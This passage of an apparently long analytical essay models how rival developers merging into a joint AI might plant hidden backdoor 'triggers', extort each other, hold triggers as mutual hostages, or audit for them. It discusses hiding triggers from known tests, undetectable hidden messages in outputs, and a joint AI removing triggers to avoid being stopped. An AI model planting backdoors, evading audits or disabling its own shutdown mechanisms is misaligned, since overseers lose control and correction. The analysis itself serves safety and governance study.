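- If the parties distrust each other enough to fight, they may also be unable to agree on the check.
- A's advantage might be a way to cheat on commitments.

The last objection is especially serious here because it describes a secret trigger. If the joint AI is supposed to enforce the promise, the holder can wait for its larger share and then use another trigger to take the rest. Slepnev accepted that bargaining between AIs is very hard and would probably involve many kinds of deception. He still expected sufficiently rational agents to find some procedure, since both lose by fighting.

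A standing promise to reward proof of a trigger would also encourage parties to plant them. If the partner announces before construction that it will give 60 to anyone who proves that a trigger exists, planting one becomes worth 10 more than being honest. The offer is safer if the partner makes it unexpectedly after construction, but a party that expects such an offer may plant a trigger anyway.

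### Conditional disclosure

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) formally works out what agents could achieve by making promises of this kind. It starts with a puzzle about countries that can prove their strength. The strongest should do so to get a better deal, the next strongest should then do the same to avoid looking weaker than it is, and so on until silence is a sign of weakness. This process, which economists call unravelling, would remove the private information that leads to war.

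In one example, unravelling fails. Country 1 offers to divide some territory without knowing whether country 2 is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Country 1 thinks the two places are equally likely, and it would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong one than it would gain from an attack on the right one, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who could verify country 2's strength would also find the vulnerable site, so a strong country 2 refuses inspection. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer, which leads to war with a strong country 2.

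A trigger is an extreme case of this, because evidence that convinces the partner the trigger works may also give the partner enough information to remove it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that reveals that player's private information only to players whose devices will do the same and carry out the agreed plan. If one player uses a different device, the others punish that player and reveal nothing to it. They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under that punishment, given its private information. This includes every efficient outcome, even where the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out efficiency, because players can verify what others reveal and so no one needs an incentive to tell the truth.

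They also wrote a program that does this by running the other players' programs to see whether they would cooperate. To stop the programs from running each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that all copies do this together. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If M is the largest payoff any player can get, a player gains at most

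M[1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

by cheating. With ε at 1% and M at 100, that is about 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest making the disclosure through a secure box. Each AI puts a copy of itself inside, the copies read each other's code, and only the agreed results come out. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. For the trigger, the box might confirm that r is at least 0.8 and activate the promised share without revealing the trigger to the partner.

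DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution can do all this. An agent must prove that the code it shares is the code that controls its behaviour. A neural network's commitments may also be spread through its weights in a way that an independently trained AI can't interpret.

Parties that could verify each other's commitments this well could probably have used the same technology to check the joint AI during construction, which might have prevented the holder from planting the trigger. Conditional disclosure is therefore most useful if the technology arrives after the joint AI has been built, but the partner might then prefer to use it to search for the trigger.

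### Paying for removal

Suppose the partner believes the threat and is willing to pay to have the trigger removed. The holder promises to remove it in return for a single payment, after which they go back to an even split. A holder with r at 0.8 gives up an expected 82 and gets 50, so it needs a payment of at least 32. The partner's payoff rises from 7 to 50, so it would pay up to 43. A payment of 37.5 gives the same result as the earlier settlement.

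But the partner can't tell whether the holder has another trigger. The holder can prove that it has removed a particular trigger by showing that the joint AI no longer responds to it, but proving that there are no others would require a complete search of the joint AI. If the partner could do such a search, it wouldn't have needed to make concessions.

Let m be the chance that the holder has a second, equally reliable trigger and will fire it after taking the money. The partner's expected gain from the deal, before subtracting the payment, is then 43(1 − m). If m is 10%, the partner will pay up to 38.7. If m is more than about 26%, the partner won't pay even 32, and the deal fails even if the holder has only one trigger and would have kept its word.

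The partner can't protect itself against a hidden second trigger by offering less. A holder with a second trigger gives up almost nothing by surrendering the first, so it will accept any offer, while a holder with only one will refuse anything below 32. A lower offer therefore loses the holders whose promise is worth buying. Revealing one of several triggers has the same drawback, because it makes the threat more convincing but also lets the partner learn that the holder plants more than one.

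*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) has a similar result. (This is Yifan Dai, not Wei Dai, who proposed merging AIs.) In its model, a sender publicly commits to one experiment, can then run more in private, and shows a receiver only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender could run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this, and the sender could gain by being selective, the sender can never do as well as it would if it could commit to running no more. The setting is quite different from extortion, but the holder of a trigger has the same problem, because it can choose which triggers to reveal. The model also suggests that complete records of how the joint AI was built might help an honest holder get larger concessions, by limiting how many triggers it could have planted.

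The form of the payment also matters. If the partner pays everything at once, the holder keeps the money even if it fires a second trigger and fails. With a continuing share of 87.5, the holder would lose most of that share if the attack failed, so firing would be worthwhile only if r were above 86%. But the holder then has to trust the partner to keep paying after the known trigger is gone, so it may insist on keeping that trigger until the last payment. The partner has then paid for a delay, which it can use to look for the trigger or rebuild the joint AI without the holder's help.

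## Two triggers held as hostages

When only one party has a trigger, the other can search for it, stall or pay, but it can't retaliate. If both have one, each might be able to punish the other for breaking the agreement, and the triggers could then protect the merger. Rulers with no court to enforce their promises once secured them in a similar way, by handing over hostages, sometimes their own children.

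### How a hostage secures a promise

Schelling described the Cold War nuclear standoff as a huge exchange of hostages. Each side could kill the other's civilians without first taking them prisoner. He thought hostages might be the only way for enemies to strike a bargain when nobody can sue over a broken promise. But each side has to be able to see the other's power to punish an attack.

In *Credible Commitments*, a study of business contracts, Williamson (1983) distinguished commitments from threats. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Parties make commitments to each other to protect an exchange, usually to their mutual benefit. A threat is one party's attempt to gain an advantage, and it usually wastes resources. In this sense, a trigger that its holder reveals to get a larger share is a threat, while two triggers that both parties accept as security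 would be a commitment.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, worked out what a hostage can add to a deal. A supplier buys equipment that is useful only for serving one customer, who may later cancel. Suppose the equipment costs 10, making the product costs another 20, and the product is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer. Without a hostage, the supplier has to charge about 35.5 to break even, and the customer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that. If the customer pledges 10 as a hostage, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to 30. The customer then buys whenever the product is worth more than the 20 it costs to make.

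The supplier now has a reason to provoke a cancellation and keep the pledge. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally must give one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) generalizes that a hostage should be valuable to the giver and worth little to the taker, unlike collateral, which both usually value equally. By this test, a takeover trigger is bad security because it lets its holder keep what the other party pledged, whereas a disabling trigger can hurt the other party without enriching its holder.

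*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) analysed hostages with a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust or gain more by abusing it. The first player expects abuse and refuses, so both miss a worthwhile deal. A hostage solves this if the second player loses it only by abusing the trust and values it more than the extra gain from abuse. If keeping an agreement is worth 50 to the second player and breaking it is worth 70, the hostage must be worth more than 20 to them.

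A hostage binds the person who gives it, and it can also compensate the victim or signal that the giver is reliable. Raub reports that in experiments, compensation strongly affected trust. A disabling trigger offers no compensation, since firing it leaves the victim with even less.

The hostage may not be much of a signal either. Raub finds that a hostage reveals who is reliable only if reliable people lose less by giving it. Suppose a party has a takeover trigger and its partner holds a disabling trigger that makes an attack unprofitable. The party can still get 50 by merging and behaving honestly, compared with 35 by competing. Its willingness to accept the arrangement is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the partner's trigger stopped working.

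### Two secret triggers

Suppose each builder has hidden a takeover trigger with r at 0.8 and doesn't know about the other's. Each thinks that firing is worth 82 and honesty only 50, so each plans to fire. Neither trigger deters the other builder, who doesn't know it exists. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter for the same reason, because it was never announced.

Both holders are also too optimistic. If each is equally likely to fire first, and the first attempt settles the matter, each can expect 44.5, the average of 82 and 7. That is less than the 50 each would have if neither fired. The first attempt might not settle the matter, because the captured AI could still contain the loser's trigger.

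Secret disabling triggers also don't deter cheating. A party with one can stop the joint AI after its partner cheats, but the partner didn't know about this risk when it decided to cheat.

Two secret triggers can serve as an exchange of hostages only if both parties reveal them, but the first to do so warns a rival that may be ready to fire its own. The parties would need to disclose simultaneously, perhaps through a conditional arrangement like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton designed.

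### Two known takeover triggers

Suppose each party knows the other has a takeover trigger with r = 0.8. If both fire at once, the struggle destroys half of the joint AI's value and leaves each party with 25. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 7, 82 |
| **A fires** | 82, 7 | 25, 25 |

Firing gets A 82 instead of 50 if B holds back, and 25 instead of 7 if B fires. B faces the same payoffs, so both fire and get 25, although both would have preferred 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing about each other's triggers doesn't help the parties escape it.

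The result depends partly on the assumed 25. If firing together destroyed everything, a party certain of an attack would do better to hold back and keep its 7. But neither party can be certain, and in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each fires about 82% of the time.

Fearon's two gunslingers have the same reason to shoot first. Schelling pointed out that if both men in such a duel were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first. A balance of terror is therefore stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

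Two takeover triggers could meet this condition in principle. Let s be the chance that the attacked party can still fire its own trigger and bring about the struggle that leaves each with 25. Attacking first is then a mistake if

82(1 − s) + 25s < 50, so s > 32/57, or about 56%.

The attacked party would want to fire back, because a payoff of 25 is better than 7. But the arrangement is unpromising because that party's trigger may not survive the attack. The purpose of a takeover is to make the joint AI ignore the other party, and an attacker that controls the AI even briefly can tell it to do so.

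### Two known disabling triggers

Schelling distinguishes weapons for striking first from weapons for striking back. The ideal weapon for striking back is a well-hidden missile with a very dirty warhead and poor aim. It can devastate a country but can't destroy protected missiles, so its owner gains nothing by using it early. A weapon suits a first strike if it is good at destroying the enemy's missiles, or if it is too exposed to survive an attack. Exposed weapons also give the enemy a reason to attack, because the enemy knows their owner risks losing them by waiting.

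Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, accepted that weapons aimed at civilians can be more stabilising than weapons aimed at armies. A takeover trigger resembles a first-strike weapon, since it disarms the other party and may not survive that party's attack. A disabling trigger is closer to a retaliatory weapon, because its holder only loses by firing it first.

Suppose each party has a disabling trigger that the other knows about and can't remove by cheating. One party might still break the agreement in some other way, for example by getting the joint AI's engineers to favour it. This gives the cheat 70 and leaves the victim with 30. If the victim retaliates, the joint AI stops and each party ends up with 10. That is less than the 20 assumed for a shutdown before anyone has cheated, because the dispute has done damage of its own. If p is the chance of retaliation,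 cheating doesn't pay when

70(1 − p) + 10p < 50, so p > 1/3.

Here, p is the chance that the trigger survives and the victim is willing to fire it. If the trigger survives 70% of the time and the victim would then fire it half the time, p is 35%, which is barely enough.

Being willing to use the trigger is the harder part. After a nuclear attack, the victim's own cities may already be in ruins, so it has less to protect by holding back. In a merger, both parties hold the same machine hostage, so a victim that stops the joint AI gives up 30 to get 10.

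How much it gives up depends on how much the cheat has taken:

| Amount taken | Chance of retaliation needed to deter | Victim's payoff if it does nothing | Victim's payoff if it retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 33% | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 56% | 0 | 10 |

A victim that has lost everything gains by retaliating, so its threat to retaliate against a complete takeover is easy to believe. Even a small chance of retaliation would be enough to deter a small theft, but the threat to retaliate over one is hard to believe.

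Schelling saw the same difficulty in nuclear strategy. If both superpowers had forces that would survive any attack, neither could credibly threaten total war over a minor attack on another country. He thought limited retaliation might be more believable and less likely to look like the start of an all-out attack. A trigger that stopped only part of the joint AI could serve as limited retaliation. If each party would lose 8 when it was used, it would deter a theft of 5 provided the chance of its use was above 62.5%, and the victim would lose 8 instead of 35 by using it.

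### Making retaliation believable

In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells a story from England's twelfth-century civil war. King Stephen was besieging Newbury Castle, which John Marshall held for Stephen's rival Matilda. John promised to surrender if no help came within three days, and gave Stephen his son William as a hostage. He used the time to bring in supplies and troops, then refused to surrender. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and the means to make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it, and William grew up to govern England as regent.

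Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to John. A party that has secretly kept a copy of the joint AI is in John's position, because it can replace what it stands to lose. If a copy would leave the cheat with 45 after a shutdown, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 80%, instead of 33%, to deter cheating. Parisi points out that a hostage often has no market price, so its taker may not know its value to the giver.

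Stephen's other weakness was that once John had cheated him, he had nothing to gain by killing William. Friedman suggests that John might have kept his word if Stephen had been the kind of man who would kill William anyway. An online summary of Williamson's 1983 article dismisses the use of hostages altogether on similar grounds. It argues that a threat to harm a hostage is credible only if carrying it out will be the best choice when the time comes.

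That objection applies to a disabling trigger that someone has to decide to fire. It has less force against some of Williamson's business examples, in which two firms each build extra capacity to serve the other. If one firm ends the trade, the capacity it built for its partner loses most of its value without anyone deciding to punish the firm. Each firm keeps its hostage and uses it as long as the trade continues.

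The parties to a merger could try to make retaliation similarly automatic. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative ideas is automatic degradation, in which a system destroys or locks important American assets if it detects an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a system today. In a joint AI, the equivalent would be a shutdown that begins when independent monitors detect a departure from the agreed division.

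*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices because they can carry out promises with complicated conditions. It also warns that binding commitments can make extortion easier and leave people unable to intervene when the stakes are high. The parties can reduce the second danger by making retaliation uncertain. If the automatic system stops the joint AI in only 40% of the cases where it detects cheating, a party certain to be caught expects 46 from cheating, still less than 50. A false alarm then does damage only 40% of the time.

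### Pledging something outside the joint AI

A threat to retaliate would be easier to believe if retaliating didn't destroy the victim's own share. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a third party holds an asset that its owner forfeits by breaking a promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

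For a merger, the pledge would have to be worth more than 20 to prevent the cheating described above. To prevent a takeover attempt with r at 0.8, it would have to be worth more than 32. These figures apply if a party that cheats is certain to lose the pledge. If the chance is only one in two, both figures double.

Patell and Guest identify several weaknesses in escrow. If the asset goes back to its owner on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then to attack. An aggressor with powerful AI might also take the asset back by force, although it would have to strike the custodian and its victim at the same time. A pledge that looks enormous today may also be trivial to whoever controls a much more productive economy.

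A disabling trigger avoids the last problem because the hostage is the joint AI itself. If the AI becomes ten times as valuable, both the gain from cheating and the cheat's potential loss grow tenfold. An outside pledge of 25 would prevent a theft worth 20 but do little to prevent one worth 200.

### Conditions for a stable exchange

Each party has to know that the other's trigger works without learning how to remove it. Schelling thought missile submarines came close to this ideal, because an enemy could know that they existed without being able to find them. He argued that each superpower should be glad if the other's submarines were safe, because a country that fears losing its means of retaliation is more likely to strike early.

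Inspection can upset this balance. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds once immobilised a large part of America's bomber force, which would have been far more dangerous if the Soviets had known exactly when it happened and how long it would last. A partner that could test a disabling trigger continuously would likewise know as soon as retraining had broken it. Occasional proof that the trigger recently worked is therefore safer than constant monitoring.

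Having several triggers can also help. In Schelling's example, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the defender needs 100 survivors. An attacker needs just over 200 missiles to overcome a force of 200, more than 800 to overcome 400, and more than 2,400 to overcome 800, so larger forces make it harder to cheat by hiding extra missiles. Similarly, if each disabling trigger has a 30% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one of two survives is 51%, as long as the same countermeasure doesn't remove both.

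With the payoffs used here, a stable exchange needs all of the following:

- Both triggers can only disable the joint AI, so neither party gains by firing first.
- Each party believes that the other's trigger exists and works.
- A party that cheats can't remove the other's trigger beforehand or block it afterwards.
- The chance of retaliation, including the victim's willingness, is above one in three.
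- Neither party has a backup that would make a shutdown cheap.
- A party that keeps the agreement can expect the other not to fire.

The last condition matters because a party that expects a shutdown whatever it does has no reason to behave well. The holder of a disabling trigger could also use it for extortion. The other party's trigger does little to deter this, because stopping the same machine twice does no further harm. The parties have to rely on a shutdown hurting the extortionist too, or on a rule that the triggers respond only to proven cheating.

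### An undeclared extra trigger

A party could declare a disabling trigger and secretly keep a takeover trigger as well. Testing the declared trigger wouldn't reveal the other one.

The exchange can still protect the honest party, because its disabling trigger threatens whoever takes control. Suppose the hidden takeover trigger has r at 0.8, and let p be the chance that the victim stops the joint AI after a successful takeover. The attacker then gets 10 instead of 100, so an attack is worth

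0.8[100(1 − p) + 10p] + 0.2 × 10 = 82 − 72p.

This is less than 50 if p is above 44%. The victim has good reason to retaliate, since it would otherwise have nothing, so p depends mainly on whether its trigger survives.

An attacker would therefore try to disarm the victim first. Reducing the chance of retaliation from 60% to 30% raises the value of an attack from about 39 to 60. The most dangerous hidden trigger may be one that makes the joint AI ignore the partner's trigger. Undeclared disabling triggers matter less, and a spare one can even make the exchange more stable, provided the other party suspects it exists.

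### Accidents and false alarms

A more destructive hostage deters better but makes accidents worse. Raub shows that if people can lose a hostage through bad luck, they will refuse to give one that is too valuable. Suppose an accidental shutdown does as much damage as a deliberate one. The merger is then worth joining only if each party still expects more than the 35 it would get by competing.

| Each party's payoff after a shutdown | Chance of retaliation must be above | Chance of an accident must be below |
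|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 33% | 37.5% |
| −50 | 17% | 15% |

The mildest shutdown also discourages retaliation, since a harsher one that reduced the victim to 30 would leave it with nothing to lose by retaliating. These limits apply to the whole life of the merger. If the chance of an accident is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes 37.5% in the tenth year, although a late accident does less harm than an early one.

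Mistaken suspicion can be as dangerous as a technical fault. Schelling quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who pointed out that meteors and electronic interference show up on radar. If both sides sent bombers in response to false signals, each would see the other's aircraft and conclude that a real attack had begun. A party to a merger might mistake an error in the joint AI's accounts for theft, and its preparations to retaliate might look to the other party like preparations for an attack.

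A disabling trigger that survives an attack makes such mistakes less likely, because its holder has time to investigate. Schelling also distinguished between inspection that catches the guilty and inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence. In a false alarm, both sides want the truth to come out, so a system that is poor at catching a determined cheat could still prevent disaster. He recommended building more capacity for inspection and communication than normal times require, since nobody can set it up during a crisis.

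### Theft and third-party attacks

Having two triggers gives a thief two chances to steal one. If each trigger has a 2% chance per year of being stolen, there is a 33% chance that someone steals at least one within ten years. The thief can then blackmail both parties for money, or stop the joint AI at once just to do damage.

A thief could also set the parties against each other. Schelling discusses how a mischievous third party might provoke a war with an attack that either side might have committed. If the joint AI stops without explanation, each party may blame the other and give up on rebuilding it.

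The parties could reduce this risk by requiring several people to agree before a trigger works. Patell and Guest mention a precedent, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But every extra approval makes retaliation slower and gives a cheat another person to bribe or delay. If three people must agree and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the victim retaliates only 51% of the time, even if its trigger always survives.

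### An AI that removes the triggers

The joint AI may find and remove one or both triggers, either as a routine security repair or to keep anyone from stopping it. If it removes only one, the party that still has a trigger can cheat without fear of retaliation as soon as it finds out. If it removes both, cheating is worth 70 again and neither party can retaliate.

The debate about rival national AI projects raises a similar issue. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states avoid destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage them. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it, but states could deliberately increase both visibility and the ability to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more doubtful,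 arguing that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. A joint AI that is good at protecting itself could likewise leave its owners with no means of retaliation short of attacking its data centres.

The parties could tell the joint AI to preserve both triggers, but its successors would have to preserve them too. Patell and Guest consider a comparable rule, under which an AI refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and warn that it would deliberately make future AIs harder to correct. Relying on such a rule is also somewhat circular, because an AI that can be trusted to preserve two triggers through many generations could probably be trusted to preserve the agreed division, and then the parties wouldn't need hostages.

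### The people who depend on the joint AI

The payoffs so far cover only the two parties. If hospitals, factories and payment systems run on the joint AI, a shutdown also harms people who never agreed to serve as security for the parties' bargain.

Suppose outsiders would lose 400 from a sudden shutdown, and there is a 10% chance that one happens by accident. Their expected loss is 40. The two parties gain 30 more from merging than from competing and expect to lose 8 from an accident, so the merger leaves them 22 better off and they would go ahead with it. Everyone together would be 18 worse off, unless the merger also brings outsiders benefits that they would not otherwise have.

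Harm to outsiders can also weaken deterrence, because a victim may hesitate to shut down hospitals over a commercial dispute, and a cheat can count on that hesitation. But outsiders who would suffer from a shutdown have a reason to press both parties to keep the agreement.

The best remedy is probably to separate the services the public needs from the benefits the parties want. Essential services could run on a simpler backup that keeps working after a shutdown, while the parties would still lose their profits and their access to the AI's research. This preserves most of the hostage's value to the parties that gave it. But a party that can secretly use the backup for its own purposes has the same advantage as one with a hidden copy.

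### Whether a declared trigger is still secret

Once both parties know about the triggers, each knows that the other can stop the joint AI, but not what input or condition would do it. This secrecy keeps each party from removing the other's trigger, just as keeping a missile submarine's location secret protects it from attack.

A declared disabling trigger is strategically much closer to an open right of shutdown than to a hidden takeover trigger, because the partner can take it into account when bargaining. If the parties can protect an open switch, for example by giving it to a custodian neither controls, they don't need to hide anything inside the AI. An open switch is also easier to test, guard against theft and keep working when a new model replaces the old one.

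Secrecy is useful only if a cheating party could otherwise remove the switch. Even then, it has a drawback, because a party allowed to keep one hidden mechanism in the joint AI has an excuse to refuse the thorough inspection that might reveal another.

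## How suspicion alone can prevent a merger

A merger can fail even if neither party has planted a secret trigger. Each has to decide whether to hand over its resources without knowing whether the other has planted one, and a party with enough doubt will keep competing instead.

### How much doubt a merger can survive

Let q be the partner's suspicion, the probability it assigns to its rival's having a trigger that the rival would fire. If such a trigger has r at 0.8, the partner expects 7 when its rival has one and 50 when it doesn't. By refusing to merge, the partner gets 35. It should therefore merge only if

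50(1 − q) + 7q ≥ 35, so q ≤ 15/43, or about 35%.

So the partner can think there is a one in three chance of betrayal and still be right to merge. It can tolerate this much doubt because competing is so wasteful. If competition wastes less, the partner gains less by merging but loses about as much in an attack, so it can tolerate less doubt. In the table, the partner's payoff after an attack stays at 7.

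| Each side's outside option | What an honest merger adds for each side | Highest suspicion at which the partner merges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 70% |
| 35 | 15 | 35% |
| 45 | 5 | 12% |
| 49 | 1 | 2% |

The trigger's reliability, r, matters less. If the trigger were certain to work, the limit would fall only from 35% to 30%, and if r were 0.5, the limit would rise to 46%.

Some real joint projects fit this pattern, in that at least one party had a poor alternative to working together. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Britain couldn't have built an atomic weapon by itself in the short term, so it partnered with the United States under the Quebec Agreement. NASA couldn't raise enough money at home for the International Space Station, so it brought in European partners. We can't tell from these cases how much the parties suspected each other.

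Rival AI developers may have a better outside option, because they could build separate but compatible systems. If this raised the value of each side's outside option from 35 to 45, only a third as much suspicion would be enough to prevent a full merger.

The partner could also ask for a larger share to make up for the risk. With q at 40%, it expects only 32.8 from an even split, but a share of about 54 would raise that to 35. An honest rival would concede a share of up to 65, at which the partner could accept a suspicion of up to 52%. However, a larger share for the partner also makes weaker triggers worth firing, down to an r of about 28%.

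### When both sides have doubts

Both parties have to agree to a merger, so either one's doubts can prevent it. If each has a 70% chance of trusting its rival enough to merge, and they decide independently, the merger goes ahead only 49% of the time. Whenever two honest parties fail to merge, they waste 30 between them without preventing any harm.

Suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. An honest party that doubts its rival may plant its own trigger as a precaution, then fire it if it thinks an attack is coming. The rival can foresee this and become more suspicious.

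Suppose 10% of parties plant a trigger whatever happens, and the rest do so with a probability equal to half their own suspicion. If both parties reason in this way, q has to satisfy

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5q,

which gives about 18%. The merger can still go ahead. But if honest parties plant a trigger with a probability equal to 80% of their suspicion, q rises to about 36%, which is just enough to stop it. The number of parties who set out to cheat is the same in both cases.

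### Why honest parties may leave first

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how doubts about quality can ruin a market for used cars, a process economists call adverse selection. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on average quality. The owners of the best cars find this too low and stop selling. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

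The same could happen with mergers. Suppose 100 developers are willing to merge in pairs, and 20 of them have triggers with r at 0.8. The other 80 are honest and fall into four groups of 20, with outside options of 45, 40, 36 and 30. Nobody can tell who has a trigger, so an honest developer expects 50 − 43q from merging and withdraws if it can do better alone.

| Honest developers still willing | Suspicion | What an honest developer expects from merging | Who withdraws next |
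|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 41.4 | Those with 45 |
| 60 | 25% | 39.3 | Those with 40 |
| 40 | 33% | 35.7 | Those with 36 |
| 20 | 50% | 28.5 | Those with 30 |
| 0 | 100% | 7 | – |

At first only a fifth of the developers have triggers, and three quarters of the honest ones would gain by merging, but every honest developer eventually leaves. With 10 trigger holders instead of 20, suspicion would have started at 11%, merging would have been worth about 45.2, and nobody would have withdrawn. A fairly small change in the number of trigger holders can therefore decide whether any honest merger takes place.

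In practice there may be only two rivals, but the reasoning still applies. The 100 developers then represent the kinds of developer one party thinks its rival might be, and the rival's willingness to sign is evidence about which kind it is. A rival that accepts unusually poor terms looks suspicious for the same reason.

Developers with the best alternatives to merging leave first. These are probably the ones ahead in the race, and their participation would do the most to end it. A weak developer can defend itself against suspicion by showing that its alternatives are poor, for example by opening its accounts. It then has a visible, innocent reason to want the merger, but it has also shown the other side how little it would accept.

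### What an audit can do

Even an imperfect audit can make a merger possible. Suppose the partner initially sees a 40% chance that its rival has a trigger, slightly above the limit it will accept, and has a test that finds 60% of triggers and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 rivals like this one, 40 have triggers, and the test catches 24 of them. That leaves 16 trigger holders among the 76 rivals that pass. A clean result therefore lowers the partner's suspicion to 21%, which is below its limit, and the merger goes ahead.

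If the test finds only 10% of triggers, 36 of the 96 rivals that pass have a trigger. Suspicion falls only to 37.5%, and the partner still refuses to merge.

The detection rate that the partner needs depends on its initial suspicion and on what the merger adds:

| Suspicion before the audit | Detection rate needed if outside options are 35 | Detection rate needed if they are 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 47% |
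| 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 64% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 97% |

In experiments, detection rates have ranged from zero to about 60%, depending on the method and on what the auditor already knew. Some tests in that range would save the merger in the main example, and others would be useless.

Several weak tests can add up to a good one. Three independent tests that each find 10% of triggers will together find 27%, so if all three find nothing, that is enough to bring a suspicion of 40% below the limit. But similar tests may well miss the same triggers, so repeating one kind of test adds little.

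False alarms are a bigger problem when a test misses most triggers. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of honest rivals. If it finds 60% of triggers, a flagged rival has an 89% chance of having planted one. If it finds only 10%, the chance is 57%, so a partner who rejects flagged rivals would often turn away an honest one.

An audit can also discourage a rival from planting a trigger. Let d be the chance that the audit finds a trigger before the transfer, and suppose that a holder who is caught ends up with 10. Planting and firing a trigger is then worth 82(1 − d) + 10d to the holder, which is less than the 50 it would get by being honest if d is above 44%. A well-known audit that finds 60% of triggers should therefore deter this kind of rival, and the partner's suspicion ought to be low before the audit begins. If being caught only ends the merger, the holder still gets 35, and d has to be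 above 68%.

The rival may know which tests the partner plans to use and choose a trigger those tests would miss. The partner should therefore judge a test by how well it works against someone who has studied it. A test will usually perform worse against such a person than it does on average in an experiment.

### Why innocence is hard to prove

Finding a single trigger can prove that a party planted one, but an honest party can't prove that it planted none, because a search that finds nothing could have missed a trigger.

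Suppose no existing test can find half of all possible triggers. If the partner's suspicion starts at 40%, it will still be 25% after the rival passes every available test. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would have triggers and the tests would catch 20 of them, so 20 of the 80 that pass would still have one. At 25%, the partner would accept a merger that adds 15 to each side, but not one that adds only 5.

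Monitoring the joint AI's outputs also has limits. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite mathematical results showing that a model can hide messages in ordinary text or images so well that nobody, not even a superintelligent inspector, could detect them from the output alone. These results leave open whether someone could find the cause inside the model. Banerjee and Aarne accept that developers may never be certain of an AI system's integrity, so they recommend monitoring it in use.

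An honest party can't prove it has no trigger by saying so, since a trigger holder would say the same thing. It has to do something that would hurt a holder more, such as opening its training records or pledging money. But opening the records may also harm an honest company with valuable trade secrets, and its reluctance will then look like guilt.

### False accusations

Because it is so hard for a developer to prove that it hasn't planted a trigger, someone could wreck a merger with a false accusation. A third developer that would have to compete with the joint AI has the most obvious motive. One of the merging parties might also do this, perhaps to get a larger share or to escape terms that it regrets.

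The accusation doesn't have to be very convincing. The partner's suspicion will rise from 20% to above 35% if the partner thinks someone would be a little over twice as likely to make the accusation with a trigger as without one. If each side's outside option is 45 and suspicion starts at 10%, the accusation needs to be only about 1.2 times as likely.

A partner should ignore an accuser who would have made the same accusation whether or not it was true. An open accusation from a competitor may therefore do less damage than an anonymous one, because the partner can't judge the motives of someone it can't identify.

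Fabricated evidence is more dangerous. Outsiders can sometimes get text into a developer's training data, as in the DeepSeek case, so a malicious outsider could plant a trigger for the auditors to find. The auditors would naturally blame the other builder. Finding a real trigger doesn't prove who put it there, so the parties need reliable records of where each piece of data came from.

The parties could require accusers to put up money and lose it if an audit finds nothing. This would discourage malicious accusations, but if the audit finds only 60% of triggers, an accuser who is right would lose the money 40% of the time, so an employee who had noticed something odd would probably keep quiet.

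A better response is to have a good audit ready. If a false accusation raises suspicion to 40%, a clean result from the test that finds 60% of triggers lowers it to 21%, so the accusation only delays the merger. With the weaker test, the accusation would have ended the merger.

### The H20 dispute

In 2025 the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20, an American AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April before new American rules required it to get an export licence. It then couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.

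In mid-July 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company on 31 July over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked for explanations and evidence. It also mentions that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, which gave China a reason to worry whether or not Nvidia had added any.

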